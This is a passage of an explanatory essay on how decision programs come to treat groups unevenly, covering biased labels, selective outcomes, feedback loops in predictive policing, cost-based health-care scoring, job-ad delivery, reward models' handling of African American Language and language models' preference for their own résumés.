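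A cut-off of 40% would admit everybody, but colleges have limited places, and the selectors filled 600. If the program fills 600 places from the top of its ranking, it admits all 500 people with the school type and has 100 places left for the other 500. Drawing lots for those places would bring the totals to 460 from A and 140 from B, a gap of 64 percentage points in admission rates.

Testing the program against the college's records would probably not reveal the problem. With the 50% cut-off, the program's decisions agree with the selectors' in 660 of the 1,000 cases. A program that admitted every qualified applicant would agree with them in only 600, so the more discriminatory program looks more accurate.

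### St George's and Amazon

IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* recounts how Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, studied how he and his fellow assessors screened applications and wrote a program to mimic them. He wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. In 1979 the assessors and the program graded the same applicants and agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening, the stage at which the school rejected about three-quarters of its applicants.

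The program used applicants' sex directly. The national application form didn't ask about race, so the program classed people as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" by their surname and place of birth. An applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost 3 points on average.

In late 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, asked an administrator who was using the program to change one applicant's details. Collier (2020) recalls in *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* that the applicant scored 19 as a white man, which meant an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant rejection. The 18-point difference is the sum of the penalties for being non-white and for being a woman.

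Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, informed the Commission for Racial Equality, whose February 1988 report found the school guilty of discrimination. A minister told Parliament that the school accepted the finding, according to Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988). As many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race, according to *A blot on the profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), reprinted by the AI Incident Database.

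Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program added no new bias to the existing one. St George's took more students from ethnic minorities than most London medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. The case is therefore poor evidence that computers discriminate more than people do, but much better evidence that agreement with human selectors is the wrong test. The school's administrators took the 90 to 95% agreement as showing that the program could replace the panel, but a program without the penalties would have agreed with the panel less. The program made the bias easier to prove because it could be rerun with two details changed, unlike a panel of assessors.

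In *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) reports that an Amazon team in Edinburgh began work in 2014 on programs that would give job applicants one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and places, and trained them on résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

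Amazon's engineers neutralised the terms they had found, but had no guarantee that the models wouldn't use others. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. Bias wasn't the only reason, since the models also recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's account relies on five anonymous sources.

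This case can't be explained only by the fact that most of the résumés came from men, though it often is. If 90% of applicants are men, and the company hires one in ten of the men and one in ten of the women, the word "women's" doesn't help predict who gets hired, and a program that predicts hiring will give it no weight. Either Amazon had hired women at a lower rate than men with similar résumés, or the models scored résumés by their resemblance to past ones, in which case anything rare would lower an applicant's score. Dastin did not report which outcome the models were trained to predict, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

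### When the label measures something else

Some labels are imperfect measurements of something nobody can observe directly, rather than decisions about the person. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) gives the example of school grades as a measure of potential. Because of discrimination, students from one group may get higher grades than students from another group who have the same potential.

Courts in the United States use programs to estimate the risk that a person will commit another crime. These programs are usually trained to predict whether police will arrest the person again, but many crimes never lead to an arrest. Suppose that 30% of released people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, and that police arrest half of the reoffenders in the first and a quarter in the second. The recorded rearrest rates would be 15% and 7.5%. A program that knows people's addresses would rate those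 in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, which is correct for arrests even though people in both neighbourhoods reoffend at the same rate.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, cite ample evidence that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for offences that police go out looking for, such as drug and traffic offences. Many researchers therefore prefer to use arrests for violent crime, where officers have less discretion. Fogliato and colleagues checked this choice against police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016, each with one offender and one victim.

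For murder and rape, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates within each state. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders at a higher rate. Most of that difference arose because police made fewer arrests in places where a larger share of the offenders were Black. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into investigating the less serious crimes against Black victims, or that people in heavily policed communities may be less willing to help the police.

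A program trained on drug arrests would probably overstate the risk that Black defendants pose relative to white defendants, and one trained on assault arrests might understate it. Anyone who wants to correct the label has to know which way it errs, and these records can't fully show that because they leave out crimes that nobody reported to the police.

A label that is accurate where it was recorded can also be misleading elsewhere. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) gives the hypothetical example of an admissions program trained on records from a university with a climate hostile to women. If the hostility lowered women's grades, the recorded grades would be accurate, but the program would underrate women applying to a less hostile university.

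### Groups with few examples

A program can treat a small group badly even when its records are unbiased, as the essay *How big data is unfair* argues. Part of the reason is sampling error. If half of a group repay their loans, a lender's estimate of that rate will usually be within 1 percentage point of the true rate when it is based on 10,000 members of the group, and within 10 points when it is based on 100.

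The other part is that a program minimises its total errors, and a small group contributes few of them. The lender described earlier had a rule that refused 300 borrowers aged 30 or over, of whom 60% had repaid, along with 80 younger ones, of whom 90% had. The younger borrowers were refused because there were too few of them to raise the combined repayment rate to the lender's break-even point of 80%. If the sizes of the two groups had been swapped, 318 of the 380 would have repaid, or 84%, and the lender would have accepted them all.

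This can only happen when the same feature means different things in different groups. The danger is obvious when the inputs are faces or voices. *An Introduction to Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) cites 2018 research in which facial analysis systems misclassified Black women more often than white men. It also mentions that speech recognition may work poorly for people whose disability affects how clearly they speak.

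### Varying the flaws one at a time

To find out which of these flaws matters most, Ceccon and colleagues deliberately damaged the training records in seven collections. They deleted some or all of the disadvantaged group, or flipped labels, changing some of that group's favourable outcomes to unfavourable ones. They left the trait out of the inputs throughout and tested each program on undamaged records. The table shows the gap between groups, in percentage points, in how often the program correctly identified people who really had the favourable outcome. The AUC measures how well the remaining features reveal the trait.

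| Disadvantaged group and outcome | AUC for the trait | Original gap | Whole group deleted | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, high income | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Unmarried people, high income | 0.99 | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Women, disease on a chest X-ray | 1.00 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Non-white communities, low violent crime | 0.98 | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
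| People with dark skin, skin disease | 0.89 | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| People aged 25 or under, good credit | 0.79 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| African-American defendants, no new offence | 0.69 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Non-white people, being employed | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Deleting 80% of the group never widened the gap by more than 2 points, and even deleting the whole group often made little difference. Flipping labels did far more damage. For women's incomes, flipping a fifth of the favourable labels was as bad as training the program on men alone.

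Biased labels did the most harm where the other features revealed the trait well. With weak proxies, a program can't distinguish the group with the false labels, so it lowers its predictions for everybody. In the employment records, the program also wrongly classed more employed white people as not having jobs, which kept the gap between groups small. When Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies one by one, biased labels widened the gap less.

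The team also found that once 20% of the labels were false, training without the disadvantaged group's data gave a smaller gap in six of the eight comparisons than training with it. I would not rely much on this result, since the difference was larger than the variation between training runs only for unmarried people.

The undamaged test records in these experiments were only as good as the originals, and the labels for defendants have the same weakness as other arrest data. Most of the datasets are tables of facts about people, in which a feature such as education probably means much the same for every group. Speech recognition could easily behave differently. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results to excuse leaving groups out.

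### Outcomes known only for people who were selected

A bank never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem with bail, where nobody can observe what a person detained by a judge would have done if released. A developer who tests a program on past cases therefore measures its errors only among the people whom judges released or lenders approved.

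Prejudiced selection can produce a program that favors the group the selectors were prejudiced against. Suppose that 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B have identical CVs, and that 50 in each group would do the job well. Managers interview them all and can partly tell who is good. In each group, 36 of the 40 most impressive applicants would do well, as would 12 of the next 40 and 2 of the last 20. The managers are prejudiced against B, so they hire the top 80 from A and only the top 40 from B.

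Of the people they hire, 48 of the 80 from A do well (60%), as do 36 of the 40 from B (90%). A program trained on these records to predict performance, with proxies for the group among its inputs, will rate B far above A, although the groups are equally good. If it were trained on the same records to predict who was hired, it would rate A above B, giving A an 80% chance and B a 40% chance.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) uses police searches to show *bias reversal*, in which prejudice against a group leads a program to favor that group. If officers search African Americans on weaker suspicion, they will find contraband on a smaller share of those they search, so a program trained on the results will rate African Americans as less risky. This occurs only when the people choosing whom to search are prejudiced, outcomes are known only for those they choose, and they notice something useful that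 isn't in the records. In the extreme case, officers search every African American but search white people only on suspicion. The records then represent African Americans as a whole but include only the white people who looked most likely to be carrying something, so African Americans seem less risky by comparison.

*Don't Throw it Away!* describes a common remedy, which is to give more weight to selected people who had little chance of selection. A selected person who had one chance in ten counts as ten people. The estimates become erratic when the chances are small, and the method can't help with people who are never selected. It also fails in the hiring example. Each person hired from B would count as two and a half, but 90% of them would still do well, because the records don't contain the managers' impressions. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective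 Labels* that simple fixes do not guarantee fairness over time. Their own method estimates the missing outcomes and allows for the error in those estimates. In partly simulated tests, it came close to matching a program that had every outcome.

### When decisions become the next data

Once a system is in use, its decisions determine which outcome data it gets next. The lender that refused younger borrowers with short job histories had once lent to everybody, which is the only reason it knew that they repaid. After a few years of the new rule, it would have no recent repayment records for them and no way to find out that the rule was wrong.

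People may also go missing from the data because they stop using a system. In an example from *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), non-native speakers give up on a speech recognition product that works badly for them. The developer then collects data only from native speakers, and the product may become even worse for non-native speakers.

Police patrols can reinforce the bias in the records used to direct them. PredPol, a program used by police in Los Angeles and other cities, predicted crime from past incidents in each area, without data on residents' race. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland. Survey data suggest that drug use is spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records of it are concentrated in mostly Black neighbourhoods, as the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) recounts.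 In the simulation, the program sent officers to those neighbourhoods, where they would find more drug crime and add it to the records.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics for one officer and two areas. Each day the officer goes to an area with a probability equal to its share of the recorded crimes, and records a new crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate λ. If *n* is the number of crimes on record, the chance that the next new record comes from area A is

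*n*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> / (*n*<sub>A</sub>λ<sub>A</sub> + *n*<sub>B</sub>λ<sub>B</sub>)

An area's past records thus multiply its true rate. If the two areas have equal rates, the split of the officer's time settles at a random value that depends on the initial records, and the system never detects that the areas are alike. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends all the time in the area with the 11% rate.

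This can take a very long time, however. Ignoring chance, if each area starts with 100 records, the second area's share of the records will have risen only from 50% to 61% by the time there are about 26,000 records in total. The loop is much faster if the officer always goes to the area with more records, because the other area then gets no new ones. PredPol worked more like this, sending officers each day to the areas with the highest predictions.

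Crimes that residents report slow the feedback loop, because those records come in regardless of where officers are. Runaway loops are therefore most likely for offences such as drug use, which police mostly discover themselves. Ensign and colleagues show that residents' reports can't remove the distortion entirely, but their formula implies that it may be small. If two areas have crime rates of 10% and 11%, and both kinds of record get equal weight, the first area should get 47.6% of the patrols and gets 46.4%. With rates of 10% and 20%, it should get 33% and gets 27%. This assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much there is.

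### Can a program correct biased records?

Stucchio (2016) argued in a blog post that critics wrongly expect programs to pick up human prejudices. According to the post, a program uses race only when race helps predict its label, so it will correct bias in its inputs if they are informative enough.

Stucchio simulated students whose college performance depends only on ability. Two entrance tests measure ability imperfectly, and both take half a point off every black student's score. A linear model that received the test scores and race put a weight of about one-third on each test and added 0.32 for black students. This almost exactly offsets the tests' bias, which lowers the prediction by 0.33 (half a point on each of two tests, at a weight of one-third).

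Without race, the model could not make the correction. It predicted results about 0.30 lower for black students on average, although they did just as well at college. When Stucchio replaced race with three cues that were each more common among black students, the model gave the cues positive weights, which restored part of the correction. When the tests were fair, it gave almost no weight even to 28 such cues. So a proxy can help the group it reveals, and deleting proxies to protect a group may hurt it.

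Two studies besides Stucchio's simulations offer some support for this. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American lending platform whose model excluded race and gender. The model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, and including the two traits would have corrected both errors. Reid and O'Callaghan simulated hiring in *Ignorance isn't bliss* and found that removing gender from the model cut women's share of those selected from 27% to 17%. Women in the simulation had less experience than equally suitable men, and the model had been using gender to adjust for that.

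But Stucchio's correction works because the label, college performance, is honest. Suppose instead that prejudiced teachers take *p* points off black students' college results as well. The recorded result is then

*y*′ = *y* − *pz*

where *y* is the true performance and *z* is 1 for a black student and 0 for anybody else. The best weight on race falls from 1/3 to 1/3 − *p*. If *p* is one-third, the weight is zero and the program leaves the bias in the tests alone. If *p* is one-half, the weight is −1/6, and the program adds a penalty of its own. In every case it underrates black students by *p* on average, because it is predicting what the teachers will write down. More data would only make it more exact about that.

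Stucchio acknowledges that a regression can't distinguish a biased test from a real difference between groups. The same is true of a biased label. He also argues that when many different algorithms reach the same conclusion about a group, their agreement is evidence for it, as it would be if ten scientists agreed after using different methods. This argument requires the algorithms to have independent sources of information, but ten programs trained on the same teachers' marks don't, so they all inherit the same *p*.

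Stucchio has a better reply to the worry about small groups, which is that errors from too little data can favour a group as easily as harm it, and a college can reduce them by admitting enough people from the group to see how they do. He cites research on real students in which entrance tests overpredicted black students' college results and underpredicted those of women and Asian students, so correcting the tests would lower the predictions for black applicants. Whether that would be a correction depends, again, on whether college results are a fair measure.

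His argument is therefore strongest in lending, because a missed payment counts as one whoever the borrower is, although lenders see repayment records only for the people they accepted. It is weakest when the label is a selector's own decision, as at St George's, where a program that matched the panel perfectly would have had no errors to correct.

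## Can the goal that a system is built to reward favour some people?

Somebody chose repayment as the lender's label, and somebody at St George's chose agreement with the selectors as the test of its program. Such choices are rarely obvious, because an employer wants good staff, a hospital wants to help its sickest patients and a benefits office wants to catch fraud, but no database has a column for any of these aims. Designers therefore choose a target that a computer can count. Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told a US Senate committee that AI is "extremely literal", because it predicts a specific variable in a specific dataset.

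A badly chosen target can favour some people even when every record is accurate. Suppose that a call centre trains a program to pick the applicants who will finish the most calls per day. Some of its staff finish 60 calls by hurrying customers off the phone, while others finish 40 because they stay until they have solved the problem. The program will prefer applicants who resemble the faster staff. Impatience predicts the target, so anything in an application that suggests impatience earns points, even though nobody gave the program a measure of temperament. Unlike arrest records, the call centre's counts are complete, but the target rewards finishing calls quickly rather than solving customers' problems.

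A lawsuit against Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes a similar allegation about layoffs. Curl (2026), in *Meta Faces Landmark Lawsuit Alleging AI Tools Targeted Disabled Workers for Layoffs*, reports the plaintiffs' argument that AI tools scored employees by their measured activity and so gave low scores to people on legally protected leave, who had less activity to measure. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, reports that the judge declined to stop the layoffs but saw "serious questions" in the case. The activity counts could have been accurate even if the allegation is true.

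The British welfare department wanted to flag fraudulent claims, but proving fraud requires knowing what the claimant intended. The department used a simpler target, whether the claim contained an inaccuracy, which included honest mistakes. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, cites investigations that found the program's errors differed systematically by age, disability and other traits.

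### Predicting cost instead of need

The best evidence about targets comes from American health care. Many health systems run "care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year.

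For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained the inputs, scores and later outcomes of one widely used program at a large academic hospital. In a statement at a 2024 hearing, Senator Ron Wyden identified the program's developer as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

The researchers studied 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The software used one year of data about each patient to predict their total medical spending in the next. The data covered age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the care programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

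At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory tests and other measurements also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

The program predicted costs well. In the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers suggest other reasons for this gap, such as transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

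A simplified case shows how this changes who gets help. Suppose that a hospital spends $1,000 a year per unit of illness on patients in one group and $700 on patients in another, and that it admits anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. If *k* is the spending per unit of illness, a patient gets in when

illness ≥ 8,000 / *k*

Patients in the first group get in at an illness level of 8, while those in the second group need a level of 11.4. A patient in the second group with a level of 11, who costs $7,700, therefore stays out despite being sicker than some patients in the first group who get in.

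The gap arises only if the program can predict the two groups' spending separately. If it received only the level of illness, and 88% of equally ill patients belonged to the first group, it would learn an average cost of $964 per unit of illness and admit everyone at or above a level of 8.3. But the hospital's program also received past costs. In the simplified case, last year's bill shows which patients get less care for the same illness. Adding it makes the cost predictions more accurate and moves the two thresholds apart, as adding race would. More information can therefore make a program worse at its real aim when the target is a poor substitute for that aim. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines how the choice of risk factors affects which patients the same kind of health-care program identifies.

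### What happened when researchers changed the target

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new programs on the same kind of data, still without race. The programs differed only in what they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) or the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table shows what each program captured in the 3% of patients it scored highest.

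| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The hospital would have predicted cost somewhat less accurately and illness somewhat more accurately.

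The study's most quoted figure, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of automatically identified patients who were Black, comes from a different exercise. Using the original scores, the researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The rise measures how large the disparity was, but no retrained program achieved it.

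The developer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients across the country and confirmed the bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the developer replaced the cost target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

That is a large improvement, although chronic conditions helped both to define the new target and to measure its success. They are also an imperfect measure of need, because a patient has to see a doctor to get a diagnosis. Black patients in the study made 4.3 outpatient visits a year, compared with 4.9 for white patients, so the records may still understate how ill the Black patients were. The programme ultimately needs to identify the patients whom extra care would help most, and they aren't necessarily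 the sickest.

The developer had reasons for choosing cost. Insurance claims record it well, the programmes aim partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used software programs of this type by how well they predicted cost. But even a hospital that cared only about money would do better to target avoidable costs, and that change alone would have raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 21.0%.

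Doctors' judgement did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, keeping the same enrolment rates, and 29.2% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health.

After the study appeared, New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the findings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. More than four years later, Obermeyer wrote in his Senate testimony that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied "remain in use today". He was referring to a family of similar programs, and KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash* reports that he told the hearing it was unclear whether Optum's was still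 on the market. He also said that many developers still described cost-prediction programs as predicting "health risks" or "health needs".

### Who sees a job advertisement

A hospital's program ranks people already in the hospital's records, while advertising software determines who hears about an opportunity at all. The software's usual goal is to get as many views or clicks as possible for the money.

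Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, ran an advertisement for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics that they intended to reach men and women equally, but fewer women than men saw it. Many advertisers want to reach young women (especially those aged 25 to 34, according to the Lazaridis Institute), and their competing bids make these women more expensive to reach. An algorithm built to get the most views for the advertiser's money therefore shows the advertisement to more men. Lambrecht and Tucker found the same pattern on other large platforms.

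Suppose a view costs 1 cent for a man and 1.5 cents for a woman. With $60, the program can buy 6,000 views by men, but only 4,800 views if it splits them equally between men and women. It can choose the 6,000 from the prices alone, without data on anyone's sex. The prices are what other advertisers really pay, so no prejudiced selector has distorted the records either.

Facebook also chooses advertisements partly by predicting what people will respond to. Whenever a space opens on somebody's screen, advertisers compete for it in an automated auction, and an advertisement with a lower bid can win if Facebook predicts that it is more relevant to that user. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements to test how this process affects who sees them. When they varied only the budget, the audience ranged from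 over 55% men for the smallest budgets to under 45% men for larger ones. This fits Lambrecht and Tucker's explanation, because an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions for expensive users.

The advertisements' content mattered much more. The researchers placed job advertisements with the same target audience and asked Facebook to aim for clicks. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for timber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi company jobs. The share of Black users in the audience also differed greatly between some of their housing advertisements.

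If men click on timber jobs far more often, showing these jobs mostly to men will produce more clicks, but a woman who would have applied and isn't shown the job has no way to know she missed it. Ali and colleagues also showed that Facebook's predictions could skew delivery before users had reacted. They advertised with stereotypically male and female pictures that were over 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square while a computer could still read the image. Facebook still delivered the male and female pictures to different audiences. The researchers caution that they measured only their own advertisements and can't say how skewed job and housing advertisements are in general.

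In a 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender and certain kinds of location. The settlement removed these traits from advertisers' choices but didn't change what the delivery software was built to maximise. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) describes an outside audit which found that two of the company's audience tools were still demographically biased after the settlement.

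A later settlement led to a different approach, the Variance Reduction System. It compares the people who see an advertisement with those who were eligible to see it, and adjusts delivery to narrow the difference. Meta estimates the difference from a sample of users, with a target size of 6,000. The 2025 evaluation examines the system's disadvantages for users and advertisers, and calls for Meta to be open about how it manages the trade-off. Before that evaluation, the only outside check was apparently by a reviewer who received Meta's compliance reports.

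The dispute has also reached Europe. In October 2026 Berty Bannor, a lawyer at the Dutch women's rights organisation Bureau Clara Wichmann, said that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had found that Meta discriminates by sex when it shows job advertisements (Anadolu Ajansı, *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*). The campaign group Global Witness had paid to advertise real vacancies on Facebook with gender-neutral pictures and wording, and found that Facebook showed them selectively to men or women.

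### How bad is each kind of mistake?

Even with a good target, somebody has to decide how high a prediction must be before the system acts on it. This depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, such as detaining a defendant who would not have committed another crime, and *M* the cost of a miss, such as releasing one who would. If *p* is the probability of a new crime, detention has the lower expected cost when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

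*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose a program sorts defendants into high risk, of whom 60% would reoffend, and low risk, of whom 20% would. These rates hold for both group A and group B, which have 100 defendants each. Half of A and a quarter of B are high risk. Who suffers from the court's mistakes then depends on how bad the court considers detaining someone who would not reoffend, compared with releasing someone who would.

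| View of the mistakes | Who is detained | Needlessly detained, A | Needlessly detained, B | Released and reoffend, A | Released and reoffend, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm is twice as bad | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Both are equally bad | High risk only | 20 of 60 | 10 of 70 | 10 | 15 |
| A miss is five times as bad | Everybody | 60 of 60 | 70 of 70 | 0 | 0 |

Future victims bear all the errors in the first row, and harmless defendants bear them all in the last. In the middle row, a harmless defendant has a 33% chance of detention if they are in group A and a 14% chance if they are in group B, although the court applies the same rule to everyone and the risk scores are equally accurate for both groups.

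A well-known dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend after release, concerned this kind of difference. The news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial discrimination because its error rates differed by race. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant the same risk whatever the person's race. Joshua Loftus and colleagues explained in a 2018 paper that error rates and the meaning of scores can't both be equal across groups except in special cases, such as when predictions are perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

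The lender that refused young borrowers had a threshold that also depended on how much it lost when a borrower defaulted. If it had lost $150 on a default instead of $400, its threshold would have been 60% instead of 80%, and it would have lent to everybody. Whether 72 reliable young borrowers got a loan therefore depended on a cost figure that contained no information about age.

### Goals learned from human preferences

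Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so the developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, often base the goal on people's judgements. They show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then train a second program, called a *reward model*, to score the preferred answers higher, and adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. The language model is likely to pick up whatever the reward model scores highly, even if the people comparing answers never meant to reward it.

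A reward model might reward or penalise dialect. Even if a user never mentions race, a chatbot may receive text in African American Language, a variety of English spoken by many Black people in the United States and Canada. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) took 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and used automatic rules to translate the texts into this dialect. They then checked how often 17 reward models still gave the preferred answer the higher score. All 17 were less accurate on the translated texts, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

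In one example, somebody asks for their partner's phone PIN. A reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN when the text was in mainstream English, but did the reverse in the translated version. Such a mistake could make a chatbot less safe for some users.

All 17 models also gave higher scores to mainstream English answers than to the same answers translated into the dialect. This could partly be a reaction to awkward translation, since reviewers who checked some of the translation rules rated the results only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 texts that people had written in the dialect, with human translations into mainstream English, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored the dialect higher and two showed no significant difference. A weakness of this second test is that the researchers had to score the texts without any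 prompt.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a similarly unstable pattern in ten newer reward models. Each model scored the same correct answer to a problem written once in Mainstream English and once in African American Language. Eight of the ten gave significantly different scores on average, but the direction depended on the task. Scores were higher for Mainstream English on algorithm problems and slightly higher for African American Language on logic and planning. The differences were small. In one family of models, further training reversed the difference instead of removing it, and when Yang tested words alone, those found only in the African American Language texts scored higher than those found only in the Mainstream English texts.

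These results show that dialect can change a reward model's score when the meaning stays the same, which is enough to breach the influence standard. They do not support the claim that reward models consistently penalise African American Language. Yang did not train any language models with these rewards, so the study can't show how much of the effect carries over to a finished chatbot.

### Résumés written by the same model

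Employers now use language models to screen résumés, and many applicants use them to write résumés. Earlier research found that language models tend to rate their own text above text by people or other models. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tests for this preference on otherwise equivalent résumés and presents evidence that this preference can distort how employers evaluate candidates.

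An employer can favour some applicants without intending to. It may ask a model only to find the best candidates, but if the model treats its own style as a sign of quality, applicants who use the same model gain an advantage.

This could also create a gap between groups. Suppose 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B are equally qualified, and 60 in A and 30 in B used the employer's model to write their résumés. If the model always ranks the résumés it wrote above the others and the employer interviews 45 people, about 30 will come from A and 15 from B. This is an extreme case, since a real preference would be weaker. The gap would also depend on who uses which model. An applicant can change models more easily than dialects, but this only helps if they know which model the employer uses.

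### Choosing a better goal

Choosing a better target can reduce bias. The health-care study is good evidence for this, because changing the target greatly reduced the disparity without adding race to the inputs or using a new training method. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* offers some further support. It compares how readily a program can learn from the data on different groups, and finds a large difference between high-risk Black and white patients when the target is total cost, but no statistically significant difference when the target is active chronic conditions. Designers could use this comparison to choose a target before they build a system.

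However, both studies concern the same problem, and hospitals' own records contained an unusually good alternative to cost. The call centre might do something similar by predicting how many customers will not need to ring again. An employer that wants to predict good judgement may have nothing better than managers' ratings, which may be prejudiced.

Coston proposes a statistical test for programs that may be predicting the wrong thing. The user names one or more acceptable targets, such as grades and later employment, and one unacceptable target, such as race. The test adjusts the program's scores separately for each target and compares the average prediction errors. The program passes if there is enough evidence that

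error for the unacceptable target > error for every acceptable target

In an admissions example, the program passed the test for gender but not for race. A failure is inconclusive because there may be too little data. A pass is also limited evidence, because a program could predict success slightly better than it predicts race and still predict race very well.

The unacceptable target doesn't have to be a personal trait. Coston suggests checking whether a tool for diagnosing depression is really detecting chronic pain, and a hospital could likewise check whether its scores predict high spending better than serious illness. Obermeyer recommends that public health programmes require developers to state exactly what their software predicts, and then test its accuracy on independent data, overall and for protected groups. A buyer could do this without seeing inside the program. But the original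 health-care program would do well on these tests if its stated target were cost, so the buyer also has to ask whether cost is the right thing to predict.

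## Do language models judge applicants evenly once names and traits are removed?

The health-care program predicted one number, and a buyer could ask what that number represented. An employer that screens applicants with a language model may give it only a job advertisement, a résumé and a request to say whether the person deserves an interview. The input is the whole text, so there is no list of features from which to delete a trait. The employer usually hasn't trained the model on its own records. How the model rates an applicant depends on the vast amount of writing it learned from and on later training by its developer, and the employer can seldom inspect either.

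Leaving a trait out therefore means editing the text. Software can remove names, pronouns and dates of birth, but an applicant's languages, clubs, colleges and phrasing remain. In the linear model described earlier, a proxy gained weight only if the missing trait helped to predict the employer's label. A language model can acquire such weights from text unrelated to the vacancy. It may have learned from novels and web pages to associate a hobby with a kind of person, and that kind of person with a kind of job.

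### Anonymous résumés in Singapore

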